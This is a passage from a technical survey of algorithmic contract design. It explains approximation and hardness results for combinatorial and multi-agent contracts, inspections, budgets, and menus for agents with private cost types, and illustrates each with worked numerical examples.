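The improved scheme guesses one action from the optimal set and uses its cost to find the right range for δ. This works if costs are additive or subadditive. If costs are supermodular, a set can cost far more than its actions do separately, so the cost of one action can't be used to estimate the cost of the set. The 2026 lower-bound paper left this case open, and *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (Deng, Li and Liu, September 2026) settled it. Its scheme allows any nonnegative costs, provided that rewards are monotone and subadditive, because it finds the range from the reward of one action rather than its cost.

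The proof first compares the highest possible welfare, W, with the principal's best utility, P*. At a share of 0 the agent's utility is 0, and at a share of 1 it is W. In between, it rises at a rate equal to the reward of the set he is taking, so W is the sum of these rewards over all shares from 0 to 1. Now group the actions by the share a at which the agent first takes them. By subadditivity, the reward of his set at any share is at most the sum of the rewards of the groups that have appeared so far. A group B therefore contributes at most (1 − a)f(B) to W. But the principal could offer the share a herself, and she would then earn at least (1 − a)f(B), so this amount is at most P*. There are at most n groups, which gives

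P* ≤ W ≤ nP*.

In the additive example, the three contributions are ⅔ · 0.3 = 0.2, ½ · 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. They add up to the highest welfare, 0.4, and none exceeds the principal's best utility, 0.25. The earlier bound for linear contracts, which counted every set of actions as a separate action, would have shown only that W is at most 2ⁿ times P*.

Next, let S* be the agent's set under the optimal contract, and let j be the action in it with the largest reward on its own. The reward of S* is at least f({j}) and at most n times that. Since P* is the optimal δ times f(S*), the two comparisons together place the optimal δ between

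W/(n²f({j})) and W/f({j}).

A best-response query at α = 1 reveals W. The algorithm does not know j, so it tries all n actions in turn. For each action, it searches a range in which the largest δ is n² times the smallest. This takes about (2 ln n)/ε steps per action. With 50 actions and an accuracy of 10%, the whole search takes about 3,800 best-response queries.

The form of the costs does not matter because they enter this argument only through the agent's choices. This also limits the theorem's practical use, since it bounds only the number of queries, and with arbitrary costs even a single best response may be infeasible to compute. Deng and colleagues also showed that coming within a relative error of about 2⁻ⁿ again takes exponentially many queries, because at that precision the algorithm has to identify the secret set. They leave open whether the result extends to rewards that are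 not subadditive.

### Agents with deadlines

Access to demand queries is a strong assumption when the agent's problem is computationally hard. In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries*, Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues (2025) consider an agent who must fit tasks into a limited time. Even with additive rewards and no principal, choosing the best tasks is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but has an FPTAS. An oracle for demand queries would solve it exactly, which would remove the difficulty they want to study.

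A deadline can also make rewards non-submodular. Suppose the agent has two days. Task A takes both days and adds 0.5 to the probability of success, while tasks B and C take one day each and add 0.3 each. Adding C to his options gains nothing if he has only A, but it raises the probability by 0.1 if he has A and B, because he can then do B and C instead of A.

Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a contract that is close to optimal for the principal together with a set of actions that is exactly best for the agent. The same is true of finding an exactly optimal contract with a set that is only close to best for the agent. If both need only be within a factor of 1 − ε of optimal, an FPTAS exists. When the set must satisfy several limits at once, such as time and money, there is a PTAS but no FPTAS unless P = NP, as in the knapsack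 problem with several limits.

As with δ-IC contracts, the guarantee assumes that the agent takes the nearly best set the algorithm recommends. That seems more reasonable here, since an agent who cannot solve his own problem exactly cannot be expected to choose the best set.

### When the agent's problem is easy

In the hardness proof based on adding up numbers, the agent's choice was itself hard to compute. Dütting and colleagues identified a natural problem where that choice is easy to compute, but the number of critical values can still grow faster than any polynomial, too many to list efficiently. Each action assigns a resource to a task, each resource can serve one task, and the reward is the value of the best assignment among the actions taken. Standard matching algorithms find the agent's best response. If the cost of an action depends only on the resource, or only on the task, the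 problem reduces to gross substitutes and the principal can find her best share efficiently. Dütting and colleagues left open whether she can do so for general costs.

*The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (Klimm, Lippke and Warode, November 2026) proves a hardness result of this kind for an agent who chooses how much effort to put into each activity. His total effort on various groups of activities is limited, so the effort he puts into one activity can restrict how much he can put into others. In the paper's example, he has three hours and can spend at most one of them on activity 1. An hour of activity 1 earns 27 and an hour of activity 2 earns 81. Spending x₁ hours on activity 1 and x₂ hours on activity 2 costs him x₁²/2 + 3x₂².

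At a share of 4/27, or about 15%, the agent works all three hours, one on activity 1 and two on activity 2, and the principal earns 161. He keeps this split until the share reaches 11/54, about 20%, when he starts to move time from activity 1 to the more rewarding activity 2. At 1/3 he has moved all of it, and the principal earns 162, slightly more than at the first peak. With more activities, the agent's response can change direction exponentially many times. His best response to any given share is easy to compute, but Klimm and colleagues proved that finding the principal's best share is NP-hard. If costs are linear instead of quadratic, there are only about n² shares to check.

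Approximation is very easy, however, when costs are quadratic. Without limits on effort, the agent's effort would be proportional to his share α, so the principal's utility would be proportional to α(1 − α), which peaks at α = 1/2. With limits, raising the share never increases the reward by more than the same proportion, so she never needs to offer more than half. The optimal δ is therefore at least 1/2, which settles where to stop. To get within 10% of the optimum, she can try the same seven shares in every instance, however many activities there are.

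### Actions in sequence

In all these models, the agent chooses his actions before learning whether any of them worked. Baldwin and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 and 2026, including one by Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, in which the agent acts step by step instead.

The principal can earn more when the agent sees the result of one action before choosing the next. Suppose the agent can make two attempts, each of which costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 1/2. If he must commit to both in advance, the second adds only 1/4 to the probability of success, so he needs a share of 0.4 to make both. The principal gets 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45. If he sees the result of the first attempt, he makes the second only if the first failed. The second then succeeds with probability 1/2, so a share of 0.2 is enough. The project still succeeds with probability 3/4, but the principal now gets 0.8 · 0.75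 = 0.6.

### Paying to look

A principal can sometimes pay to find out what the agent did, for example by sending inspectors to watch sales staff or installing monitoring software. In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), the principal names an action, promises a share for success, and commits to inspecting certain sets of actions with certain probabilities. She may withhold payment only if an inspection shows that the agent took a different action. The model does not allow her to pay only after an inspection, because she could then inspect once in a thousand times, pay a thousand times the cost of the work, and keep nearly all the welfare. The agent takes a single action, and the combinatorial part of the model is the cost of inspecting a set of actions.

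In one of their examples, the agent can idle, work a little or work hard.

| | Probability of success | Agent's cost | Cost of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some work | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard work | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Without inspections, the principal has to offer a share of 0.5 to get hard work, and she keeps 0.5. If she always checks whether the agent worked hard, a share of 0.35 is enough to cover his cost, and she keeps 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. She does better still by checking only a third of the time and offering 0.375. The threat is then just strong enough to deter both idling and half-hearted work, and she keeps about 0.592. (Ezra and colleagues give 17/28, or about 0.607, for a share of 0.35 and a 3/7 chance of inspection. Under those terms, though, hard work would leave the agent with nothing, while idling would earn him 0.02.)

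The principal can efficiently find the best fixed set of actions to inspect if adding actions to the set never lowers the inspection cost. She can earn up to order n times as much by inspecting at random, but the best random scheme is harder to find. Ezra and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for submodular inspection costs, which can arise when one piece of software monitors several activities. For XOS inspection costs, they proved that finding the best random scheme takes exponentially many queries, even if the algorithm can make demand queries.

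## Choosing and paying a team, 2023–2026

When each agent only decides whether to work, the principal can easily predict his behaviour, unlike that of a single agent who controls every action. The difficulty is deciding whom to hire. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022), presented at a conference in 2023, returned to this problem sixteen years after the first paper on combinatorial agency. As before, the principal sees only whether the joint project succeeds, and success is worth 1. But the reward function f can now be any monotone function with f(∅) = 0, not just one built from separate tasks combined by AND and OR.

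### What a team costs

As in combinatorial agency, a member i of the team S works if his share of the reward is at least cᵢ/f(i | S∖{i}), his cost divided by his marginal contribution. The principal pays each member exactly this share and everyone else nothing, which leaves her

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/f(i | S∖{i})) · f(S),

where the sum runs over the agents in S. She can induce any team this way unless it includes someone whose work is costly and adds nothing. Her problem is to find the set S with the largest g(S).

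In an example from Dütting and colleagues, success is worth 1 to the principal, and each of two agents can work at a cost of 0.25. Either agent alone succeeds with probability 0.5, and together they succeed with probability 0.75. A lone worker needs a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which leaves the principal 0.25 on average. If both work, each adds only 0.25 to the probability of success and needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1. The principal would then owe 2 for each success and lose 0.75 on average. If she could see effort, the pair would earn her 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, the same as one agent.

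Here f is monotone and submodular, but g rises to 0.25 and then falls below zero. Standard methods for maximizing submodular functions therefore do not apply to g.

Finding the best team is NP-hard even for additive rewards. Suppose three agents add 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the probability of success, and each one's cost is the square of what he adds. Each then needs a share of the reward equal to his contribution, so a team that contributes x in total earns the principal (1 − x)x. This is largest at x = 1/2, which she can reach by hiring either the third agent or the other two. With contributions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, no team reaches 1/2, and the most she can earn is 0.24. An algorithm that finds the best team could therefore determine whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

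A single agent with additive rewards is much easier than a team, because one share covers all his actions and has at most n critical values. In a team, the principal pays the sum of the agents' shares and has to find a good combination of them. Dütting and colleagues gave an FPTAS for teams with additive rewards. It rounds the agents' contributions to a grid and computes the cheapest team for each total contribution.

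### Hiring by price

For submodular and XOS rewards, Dütting and colleagues found an algorithm whose approximation ratio is constant, however many agents there are. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 identical agents, each with a cost of 0.0001, and that a team of k succeeds with probability √k/10. The best team has 25 members. It succeeds half the time, its members' shares add up to about 0.25, and it earns the principal 0.376.

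The algorithm first separates large agents, who would need more than half of the reward even if they worked alone, from small ones. An agent adds no more to a team than he achieves alone, so he needs at least as large a share in a team. Two large agents would therefore need more than the whole reward, so the best team S* has at most one. This means the principal's best utility is at most what she could earn from a single agent plus the reward that the small agents in S* produce. The algorithm checks each agent alone and then looks for a good team of small agents. For simplicity, suppose S* contains only small agents and the algorithm knows f(S*), but not S* itself.

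It next sets a price for each agent. Let mᵢ be the marginal contribution of agent i to S*. The shares cᵢ/mᵢ add up to at most 1, since the principal would otherwise lose money, and the contributions mᵢ add up to at most f(S*). Since √cᵢ is the product of √(cᵢ/mᵢ) and √mᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ √cᵢ ≤ √f(S*).

If each agent's price is ½√(cᵢf(S*)), the prices of the agents in S* sum to at most half of f(S*). Let T be the answer to a demand query at these prices. After subtracting prices, T is worth at least as much as S*, so its reward is at least half of f(S*). Each member of T also adds at least his price to the reward, because otherwise removing him would increase the reward minus prices.

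But T may be too large to be profitable. In the example, each price is about 0.0035, and even the hundredth agent adds 0.005, so T contains every agent. Each agent would then need a share of about 0.02, and the principal would owe nearly twice the reward.

A team S is affordable if each member i adds at least √(2cᵢf(S)) to the reward, because the shares then add up to at most 1/2. Each share is at most half of the member's contribution divided by f(S), and the contributions add up to at most f(S). The condition is easier to meet when f(S) is small, so the algorithm removes agents from T until T's reward is at most f(S*)/32.

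The agents who remain add at least as much as before if rewards are submodular, but they may add less if rewards are XOS. In the earlier XOS example, any one or two of three elements are worth 2 and all three are worth 3. Each element adds 1 to the full set, but once one leaves, neither of the other two adds anything to the pair. To deal with this, Dütting and colleagues proved a scaling lemma, which shows that the algorithm can shrink T to roughly any chosen lower reward while every remaining agent contributes at least half as much as before.

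To do this, the algorithm repeatedly removes the agent who has lost the largest share of his original contribution. Each removal lowers the reward by that agent's current contribution. If every removed agent had lost more than half of his original contribution, the reward could not fall by half. So at some step, the next agent to be removed still has at least half of his original contribution. The other remaining agents do too, since none of them has lost a larger share. The algorithm stops at that step.

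The smaller team U meets the affordability condition, because each member adds at least

¼√(cᵢf(S*)) = √(2cᵢ · f(S*)/32) ≥ √(2cᵢf(U)).

The principal keeps at least half of f(U). If no single agent contributes much, f(U) is at least about f(S*)/64, so she earns at least about f(S*)/128. Because f(S*) is unknown, the algorithm can try a geometric sequence of guesses whose length grows with log n. Dütting and colleagues proved an approximation ratio of 258, which allows for agents who contribute a lot and for errors in the guess.

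That is far too weak to be useful in practice. In the example, f(S*)/32 is about 0.016, less than the 0.1 that one agent achieves alone, so the guarantee comes entirely from the best single agent, who earns the principal just under 0.1.

In September 2026 Michal Feldman, Maya Schlesinger and Shay Shani reduced the ratio for submodular rewards from 258 to 3.287 in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*. They kept the square roots but set the prices to √(cᵢx) for many values of x. If every member of a team U adds at least his price to the reward, their shares total at most f(U)/x. The principal then keeps at least f(U)(1 − f(U)/x), which is largest when f(U) = x/2. So the algorithm shrinks the demand set until its reward is as close as possible to x/2. The analysis also accounts for how much of the reward goes to paying the best team, and defines large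 agents relative to that amount instead of half the reward.

In the example, the proof relies on a value of x near 0.5. The demand set then has 50 agents, and the algorithm shrinks it to six, who earn the principal 0.238. At x = 1, the demand set is the best team of 25.

### Why value queries are enough

With submodular rewards, an algorithm can find a good team without demand queries. But for a single agent with many actions, no polynomial-time algorithm using only value queries achieves any constant approximation ratio unless P = NP.

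This is because demand queries play different roles in the two problems. For a single agent, the answer to a demand query is the set of actions he will take, and a nearly optimal set may be very different from the one he chooses. In a team, the algorithm uses demand queries only to find candidates to hire. Once it has a candidate team, it can use a few value queries to work out each member's contribution and hence the share he needs.

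An approximate answer is therefore good enough. Known algorithms use value queries to find a set whose reward minus prices is at least what any other set would give if its reward were reduced to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of its value and its prices were still subtracted in full. Some members may add less than their price, so the contract algorithm removes them before it shrinks the set. The original analysis gave a ratio of 642.7 with value queries alone, and Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani lowered it to 6.128.

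This does not work for XOS rewards. In *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023), Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger proved that no algorithm making polynomially many value queries can guarantee an approximation ratio below n^(1/6)/4, where n is the number of agents. The bound grows slowly, reaching only 2.5 for a million agents, but it rules out a constant ratio.

### Where approximation stops

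The table summarizes what is possible when each agent either works or shirks. The guarantees assume demand queries unless the table says otherwise.

| Reward function | Best guarantee | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | FPTAS | Exact optimum is NP-hard |
| Weighted rank, partition matroid | FPTAS | Exact optimum is NP-hard |
| Weighted rank, any matroid | PTAS | No FPTAS |
| OXS | Ratio of 3.287 | No PTAS unless P = NP |
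| Submodular | 3.287, or 6.128 with value queries | No ratio below about 1.03 |
| XOS | 258, or n with value queries | No PTAS; order n^(1/6) with value queries |
| Subadditive | Order √n | Order √n |
| Ultra | None | No ratio below exponential in n |

For submodular rewards, *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm using value queries can achieve an approximation ratio better than about 1.43 unless P = NP. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, ruled out a PTAS even with demand queries. Their proof hides a good team containing about a fifth of the agents. Every team of that size, k, is certain to succeed, so the reward does not reveal which team is good. But each member of the good team adds about 0.59/k, while each member of an ordinary team adds about 0.5/k. Paying the good team therefore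 takes 21% of the reward, compared with 25% for an ordinary team. Demand queries are good at finding sets with high rewards, but the good team differs only in its marginal contributions, so finding it takes exponentially many queries.

The classification is most detailed between additive and submodular rewards. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani settled whether gross substitutes rewards have a PTAS, and the answer depends on the kind of function. A matroid defines which sets are independent, and a weighted matroid rank function values a set at the total weight of its heaviest independent subset. In a partition matroid, for example, the agents belong to groups and only a limited number from each group count. If a project can use two designers, a third adds nothing unless he is better than one of the first two.

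Under such a function, the principal never has to hire a redundant agent, so some best team is independent. Each member of that team adds exactly his own weight, and the share he needs does not depend on his colleagues. The principal can set a limit on the total share and look for the heaviest independent team within it. An existing approximation algorithm for that problem gives a PTAS. For partition matroids, a table of the cheapest teams gives an FPTAS, as it does for additive rewards. General matroids do not allow an FPTAS. Squaring the costs, as in the additive example, turns the contract problem into finding a team with an exact total weight, and no fast algorithm can do that for every matroid.

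OXS functions describe a team whose members fill jobs, with one person per job. The team is worth the total value of the best assignment. That value is easy to compute, but when an agent leaves, others may change jobs. Suppose a specialist is worth 3 in his job, while a generalist is worth 1 in his own job or 2 in the specialist's. Together they are worth 4. If the specialist leaves, the generalist takes over his job and is worth 2, so the specialist adds only 2. Without the generalist, he would add 3. The specialist's share is inversely proportional to what he adds, so having the generalist on the team raises it by half.

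Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani used this effect to encode the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Two generalists, one for each group, represent each point in the network, and the principal hires one of them. Two specialists represent each link. If the link runs between the groups, only one of its specialists has a possible substitute; otherwise both do. The cheapest full team therefore corresponds to the best division, which is NP-hard to approximate arbitrarily well.

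For ultra functions, a single agent's optimal contract is easy to compute, but a team's cannot be usefully approximated. In the proof's construction with 50 agents, only teams of 26 can be profitable. In an ordinary team of 26, each member adds 1/2 and needs a share of 1/26, so the shares add up to 1 and the principal earns nothing. One hidden set of 25 agents has a slightly lower reward than other sets of its size. Anyone who joins it therefore adds slightly more than 1/2 and needs slightly less pay, which leaves the principal a small profit. Finding that set takes exponentially many queries.

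However, the small profit is only about 0.0005, so a principal who hires nobody loses very little. The theorem rules out a good ratio, but these instances do not show that a principal could lose much money.

### When each agent has several actions

*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* combines the two models by letting each agent choose any subset of his own actions. The simple formula for pay no longer works, and some sets of actions are impossible to induce. An agent drops actions if his share is too low and adds others that the principal does not want to pay for if it is too high.

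In an example from the paper, agent A can take action 1 at a cost of 0.1, action 2 at a cost of 0.24, or both. Agent B has only action 3, which costs almost nothing.

| Actions taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 7/16 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 9/16 | 1 | 1 |

The principal does best by inducing actions 2 and 3. When B works, A's switch from action 1 to action 2 raises the probability of success by 7/16 and costs him an extra 0.14, so he needs a share of 0.14/(7/16) = 0.32. The principal keeps about 0.68. If she stops paying B, B stops working, so A's switch adds only 5/16 and he needs a share of 0.448. At 0.32 he goes back to action 1. One agent's idleness cannot make another do less when rewards are submodular and each agent has only one action, because each agent's work is then at least as valuable after a colleague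 stops.

An equilibrium still exists under every contract. Let Sᵢ be the actions that agent i takes and αᵢ his share of the reward, and consider the quantity

f(S) − Σᵢ c(Sᵢ)/αᵢ.

When agent i changes his actions, this quantity changes by 1/αᵢ times the change in his utility. So no agent can gain by deviating from a set of actions that maximizes it. A single demand query finds such a set if the price of each action is its cost divided by its agent's share αᵢ. But other equilibria may exist, and the agents may not play the one the principal wants.

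Dütting and colleagues dealt with this by using a weaker condition than equilibrium, called subset stability. A set of actions is subset-stable if no agent gains by dropping some of his actions, even if he would gain by adding or exchanging some. They proved a doubling lemma for submodular rewards: if S is subset-stable under some shares, and the principal doubles those shares and adds a tiny amount to each, then every equilibrium produces a reward of at least half of f(S).

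To see why, take any equilibrium S′ under the new shares and consider the actions in S that agent i leaves out of S′. At his old share, his part of the reward these actions added to S covered their cost. At more than twice that share, he would not gain by adding them to S′, so they would add at most half as much to S′ as they added to S. Because returns diminish, the amounts the missing actions added to S, summed over all agents, are at most f(S), and adding all of these actions to S′ would raise its reward by at most f(S)/2. The resulting set contains S, so its reward is at least f(S), and the reward of S′ must be at least f(S)/2.

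If no agent dominates the best team, the algorithm finds a subset-stable set whose shares add up to at most 1/4 and whose reward is a constant fraction of the optimum. Doubling these shares still leaves the principal about half of the reward. The search again uses square-root prices, but each agent's whole bundle of actions now has a single price, proportional to the square root of the bundle's total cost. If one agent does dominate, the algorithm uses the approximation scheme for a single agent and applies the doubling lemma to limit the harm from other agents who join in.

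For submodular rewards, the resulting contract earns a constant fraction of the optimum in every equilibrium. This is stronger than the guarantee for agents with a single action each, which assumes that the recommended agents choose to work. Computing the contract requires demand queries, because the problem includes the case of a single agent with many actions. For gross substitutes rewards, value queries are enough.

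Approximation schemes are harder to get in this model. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) rules out a PTAS even for partition matroids in which every action has the same weight, but an FPTAS exists when each agent has only one action. For additive rewards, *One Action Too Many* (2025) gives an FPTAS.

### Two agents can be hard enough

Earlier hardness proofs for teams relied on a growing number of agents, so the problem might still have been easy for small teams. In November 2026, Tomer Ezra, Michal Feldman, Mathieu Molina and Maya Schlesinger showed in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* that the problem can be hard even with two agents.

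Critical contracts extend the idea of critical values to teams. A critical contract gives each agent the smallest share at which a particular set of actions is an equilibrium. To find the best contract this way, an algorithm needs a manageable number of critical contracts, a way to search through them, and a way to find the best equilibrium under each. The table shows which of these requirements is hard to meet for a fixed number of agents.

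| Rewards | Critical contracts | Search | Best equilibrium | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matroid rank | Few | Easy | Easy | Polynomial time |
| Weighted matroid rank | Few | Easy | Hard | No PTAS |
| Certain gross substitutes | Few | Hard | Easy | No PTAS |
| Supermodular | Too many | Easy | Easy | No finite ratio |

The single-agent and multi-agent cases differ most when rewards are supermodular. A single agent with m actions then has at most m critical values. With two agents, the principal can raise one share and lower the other by the same amount, which keeps her total payment for success fixed but can move the agents' actions through exponentially many combinations. Ezra and coauthors used these combinations to represent all subsets of a list of numbers, and arranged the rewards so that the principal can profit only if some subset adds up to a target. Any algorithm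 with a finite approximation ratio would have to distinguish a positive profit from zero, and would therefore solve this NP-hard problem.

For a fixed contract, the best equilibrium is easy to find when rewards are supermodular. The algorithm starts with both agents taking every action, then has each in turn drop the actions that are not worth their cost. It ends at the largest equilibrium, which is the best for the principal if the shares add up to at most 1. The hardness therefore comes from the number of contracts to compare.

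The same paper also settled the best ratio for subadditive rewards. Dütting and colleagues had proved that no algorithm can do better than order √n, even when each agent has only one action and the algorithm can make demand queries. The best known guarantee was of order n, which hiring the best single agent achieves when each agent has one action. Ezra and coauthors found an algorithm that achieves order √n, so with 100 agents the ratio is on the order of 10 instead of 100.

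### Budgets and equal pay

Many principals must keep their total payments within a budget B, expressed as a fraction of the reward. When each agent has one action and rewards are XOS, a budget makes little difference to the computation. Feldman describes a method that turns an algorithm for one budget into an algorithm for any other, losing a constant factor. The method also works for other objectives, such as welfare or the expected reward. However, a budget can reduce what the principal achieves by a factor that grows in proportion to 1/B, so a budget of 10% of the reward can mean a reduction by a factor of order 10.

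*One Action Too Many* proves that when agents have several actions and the principal has a budget, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any finite approximation ratio for submodular rewards, even with demand queries. One obstacle is that the doubling lemma requires the principal to double every share, which she cannot do if her budget is already spent. A constant ratio is possible with either the budget or the multiple actions alone. Under both, it is still possible for gross substitutes, and the FPTAS for additive rewards works under any budget.

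Requiring equal pay is less damaging. Feldman reports that when each of n agents has one action and rewards are submodular, paying every team member the same share lowers the principal's best utility by at most a factor of order ln n/ln ln n. This bound is tight. For a thousand agents, the expression is about 3.6. A polynomial-time algorithm finds an equal-pay contract within a constant factor of the best one. For subadditive rewards, the loss can be of order √n, and Ezra and coauthors proved that it never grows faster than that, improving on the previous upper bound of order n.

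### Random and coordinated effort

In these results, the principal recommends a fixed set of actions. She might do better if agents choose at random, as in the earlier example of an OR project, where random effort earned her 1.8% more. She could also coordinate their random choices. In a correlated equilibrium, she draws a plan at random and tells each agent only his own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide whether to follow the plan before he hears his part.

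For submodular and XOS rewards, all of these possibilities together can raise the principal's utility by at most a constant factor, according to a 2025 comparison that Feldman summarizes. The constant-factor algorithms for fixed teams are therefore also within a constant factor of the best that any coordinated plan could achieve. The earlier bound for mixed equilibria with diminishing returns grew with the number of agents. For subadditive rewards, the possible gain from coarse correlated plans is of order √n.

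With supermodular rewards, coordinating the agents cannot help the principal if each agent has only one action. If agents have several actions, correlated equilibria still bring no gain, but coarse correlated equilibria can raise the principal's utility by an unbounded factor. This gain requires agents to commit before they hear their instructions. If an agent could still refuse afterwards, they might do so, and the principal would then earn only what she can with a fixed recommendation.

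## Agents with private types, 2021–2026

In the models so far, the principal knows what each action costs the agent and how likely it is to succeed. A brand that hires an influencer rarely knows this. One influencer can make a good post in an hour and another needs a day, and only the influencer knows which type he is. The principal then faces hidden types, as in auctions, as well as hidden actions.

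The principal can offer a menu of contracts, from which the agent chooses one before he starts work. Insurers do this when they offer drivers a choice of deductibles. Myerson showed in 1982 that the principal can do equally well by asking the agent for his type and assigning a contract and a recommended action to each answer. She can choose these, without doing worse, so that the agent does best by answering truthfully and following the recommendation. The contracts must then deter double deviations, in which the agent lies about his type and also changes his action to benefit from the lie. Three groups of computer scientists began studying this combination of private types and hidden actions at about the same time and published their results in 2021.

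### A menu for two types

*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) gives an example in which the agent's cost per unit of effort is 1 or 4 with equal probability.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 30 | Units of effort | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Medium work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 20 |
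| Heavy work | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 |

The best single contract pays 4 for a reward of 10 and 8 for a reward of 30. The high-cost agent does light work and breaks even, which leaves the principal 6. The low-cost agent does medium work for an expected payment of 6, which leaves the principal 14. The principal earns 10 on average.

The principal earns 11 on average by offering a menu of two contracts. One pays the agent 4 only if the reward is 10, and the other pays 14 only if the reward is 30. The high-cost agent still does light work for 4, which leaves the principal 6. The low-cost agent would gain 3 from doing the same but gains 4 from doing heavy work for 14, so he does the heavy work and the principal keeps 16.

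A single contract cannot match this, because it offers both payments to both types. Medium work produces the reward of 10 half the time, so the payment of 4 makes it more attractive to the low-cost agent. The principal would have to pay 18 instead of 14 to get heavy work from him, and her average would fall to 9.

*Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) compares five benchmarks for the principal. The results for this example are as follows.

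| What the principal can do | Her average utility |
|---|---|
| Offer a linear contract (the best share is 40%) | 9 |
| Offer any single contract | 10 |
| Offer a menu | 11 |
| See the agent's type and offer the best contract for it | 12.5 |
| See both the type and the action | 14 |

If the principal could see each agent's type, then for a reward of 30 she would pay the low-cost agent 6 and the high-cost agent 24, and both would do medium work. She cannot offer these two contracts as a menu, because the low-cost agent would choose the one that pays 24.

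Menus help only if there are at least three outcomes. If a project can only succeed or fail, every useful contract is a payment for success, and all types choose the highest payment on the menu. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that in this case the best linear contract earns as much as the best menu.

### When one number describes the agent

In the example, the type is a single number, the agent's cost per unit of effort. Myerson's auction theory works well for such problems. A rule assigning effort to types is implementable if some payments make honest reporting optimal. When Myerson's theory is applied to hiring, a rule is implementable exactly when it is monotone, meaning that types with higher costs never get more work. Alon and colleagues asked what replaces this condition when the principal cannot see the work.

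Let x(c) be the action recommended to type c, γₖ the effort that action k takes, and qₖⱼ the probability that it leads to outcome j. A deviation plan gives the probability λ(c, c′, k) that an agent of type c reports c′ and takes action k. For each c these probabilities add up to 1. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule is implementable unless some deviation plan meets two conditions:

Σ λ(c′, c, k) qₖⱼ ≥ q₍ₓ₍c₎₎ⱼ for every type c and outcome j, summed over c′ and k, and

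Σ λ(c, c′, k) γₖc < Σ γₓ₍c₎c, summed over all the types, reports and actions.

Under the first condition, the agents who report c jointly produce the same outcomes as an honest agent of type c, so the principal cannot detect the plan. Under the second, the plan lowers the total cost of effort. If there is only one type, the theorem reduces to Hermalin and Katz's test for a single action, which the action passes if no lower-cost mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes. If the principal can see the action, the theorem reduces to Myerson's monotonicity. The proof uses linear programming duality, as Hermalin and Katz's does.

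Monotonicity is still necessary but no longer sufficient. It is necessary because if a high-cost type had to work harder than a low-cost type, the two could swap contracts and effort levels, which would lower their total cost without changing the outcomes. It is not sufficient because the principal in the example cannot get medium work from both types, even though that rule is monotone and each type would do medium work under some contract if he were the only type.

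To keep the high-cost agent from light work, his contract must pay at least 16 more for a reward of 30 than for a reward of 10. To keep the low-cost agent from heavy work, his contract may pay at most 14 more, so the two agents need different contracts. Under the other's contract, each agent would gain at least 1 by switching from medium work, the low-cost agent to heavy work and the high-cost agent to light work. Each agent's own contract must therefore pay at least 1 more on average for medium work than the other's, which is impossible. In the corresponding deviation plan, each agent reports either type half the time, the low-cost agent does heavy work, and the high-cost agent does light work, which lowers their total cost from 15 to 14.

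The other parts of Myerson's theory hold for every implementable rule. Let G(c) be the probability that the cost per unit is below c, and g its density. The virtual cost is

φ(c) = c + G(c)/g(c),

and the principal's expected utility is the average of the expected reward minus φ(c) times the effort, less whatever the highest-cost type gains. She would therefore like to give each type the action with the highest reward net of virtual cost. In an auction under the usual regularity condition, this rule is monotone, and that settles the matter. Here she also has to check for deviation plans.

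Alon and colleagues proved that the rule passes this check if costs are uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, and the highest-cost type is not worth hiring for any action. The virtual cost is then 2c, twice the real cost c, so a deviation plan that saved real cost would also save virtual cost. Since it would do so without lowering the reward, the original rule would not have been the best one. Under other distributions, a plan that saves real cost can raise virtual cost. With an exponential distribution, for example, one assignment of actions to types can have a lower total cost than another (8 against 9) but a higher total virtual cost (30.6 against 27.4).

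Suppose the cost in the example is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. The optimal rule assigns heavy work to types below 5/7, medium work to types up to 2.5, light work to types up to 5, and no work to the rest. The limits that maximize welfare are twice as high. The principal asks for less effort than that because any extra work from high-cost types raises what she must pay low-cost types.

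Monotonicity also makes the best menu easier to find when there are few actions. With 50 types and four actions, there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to assign actions to types, but only 23,426 are monotone. For each monotone assignment, one linear program tests whether payments can implement it and finds the cheapest ones. The whole search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of actions.

### Menus are hard to compute, lotteries are not

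The problem is much harder when the type can also change how productive each action is. A principal could find the best single contract by solving a linear program for every assignment of actions to types, but with five actions and 20 types there are about 95 trillion assignments. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that, even with five actions, there is no PTAS for finding the best single contract or the best menu unless P = NP.

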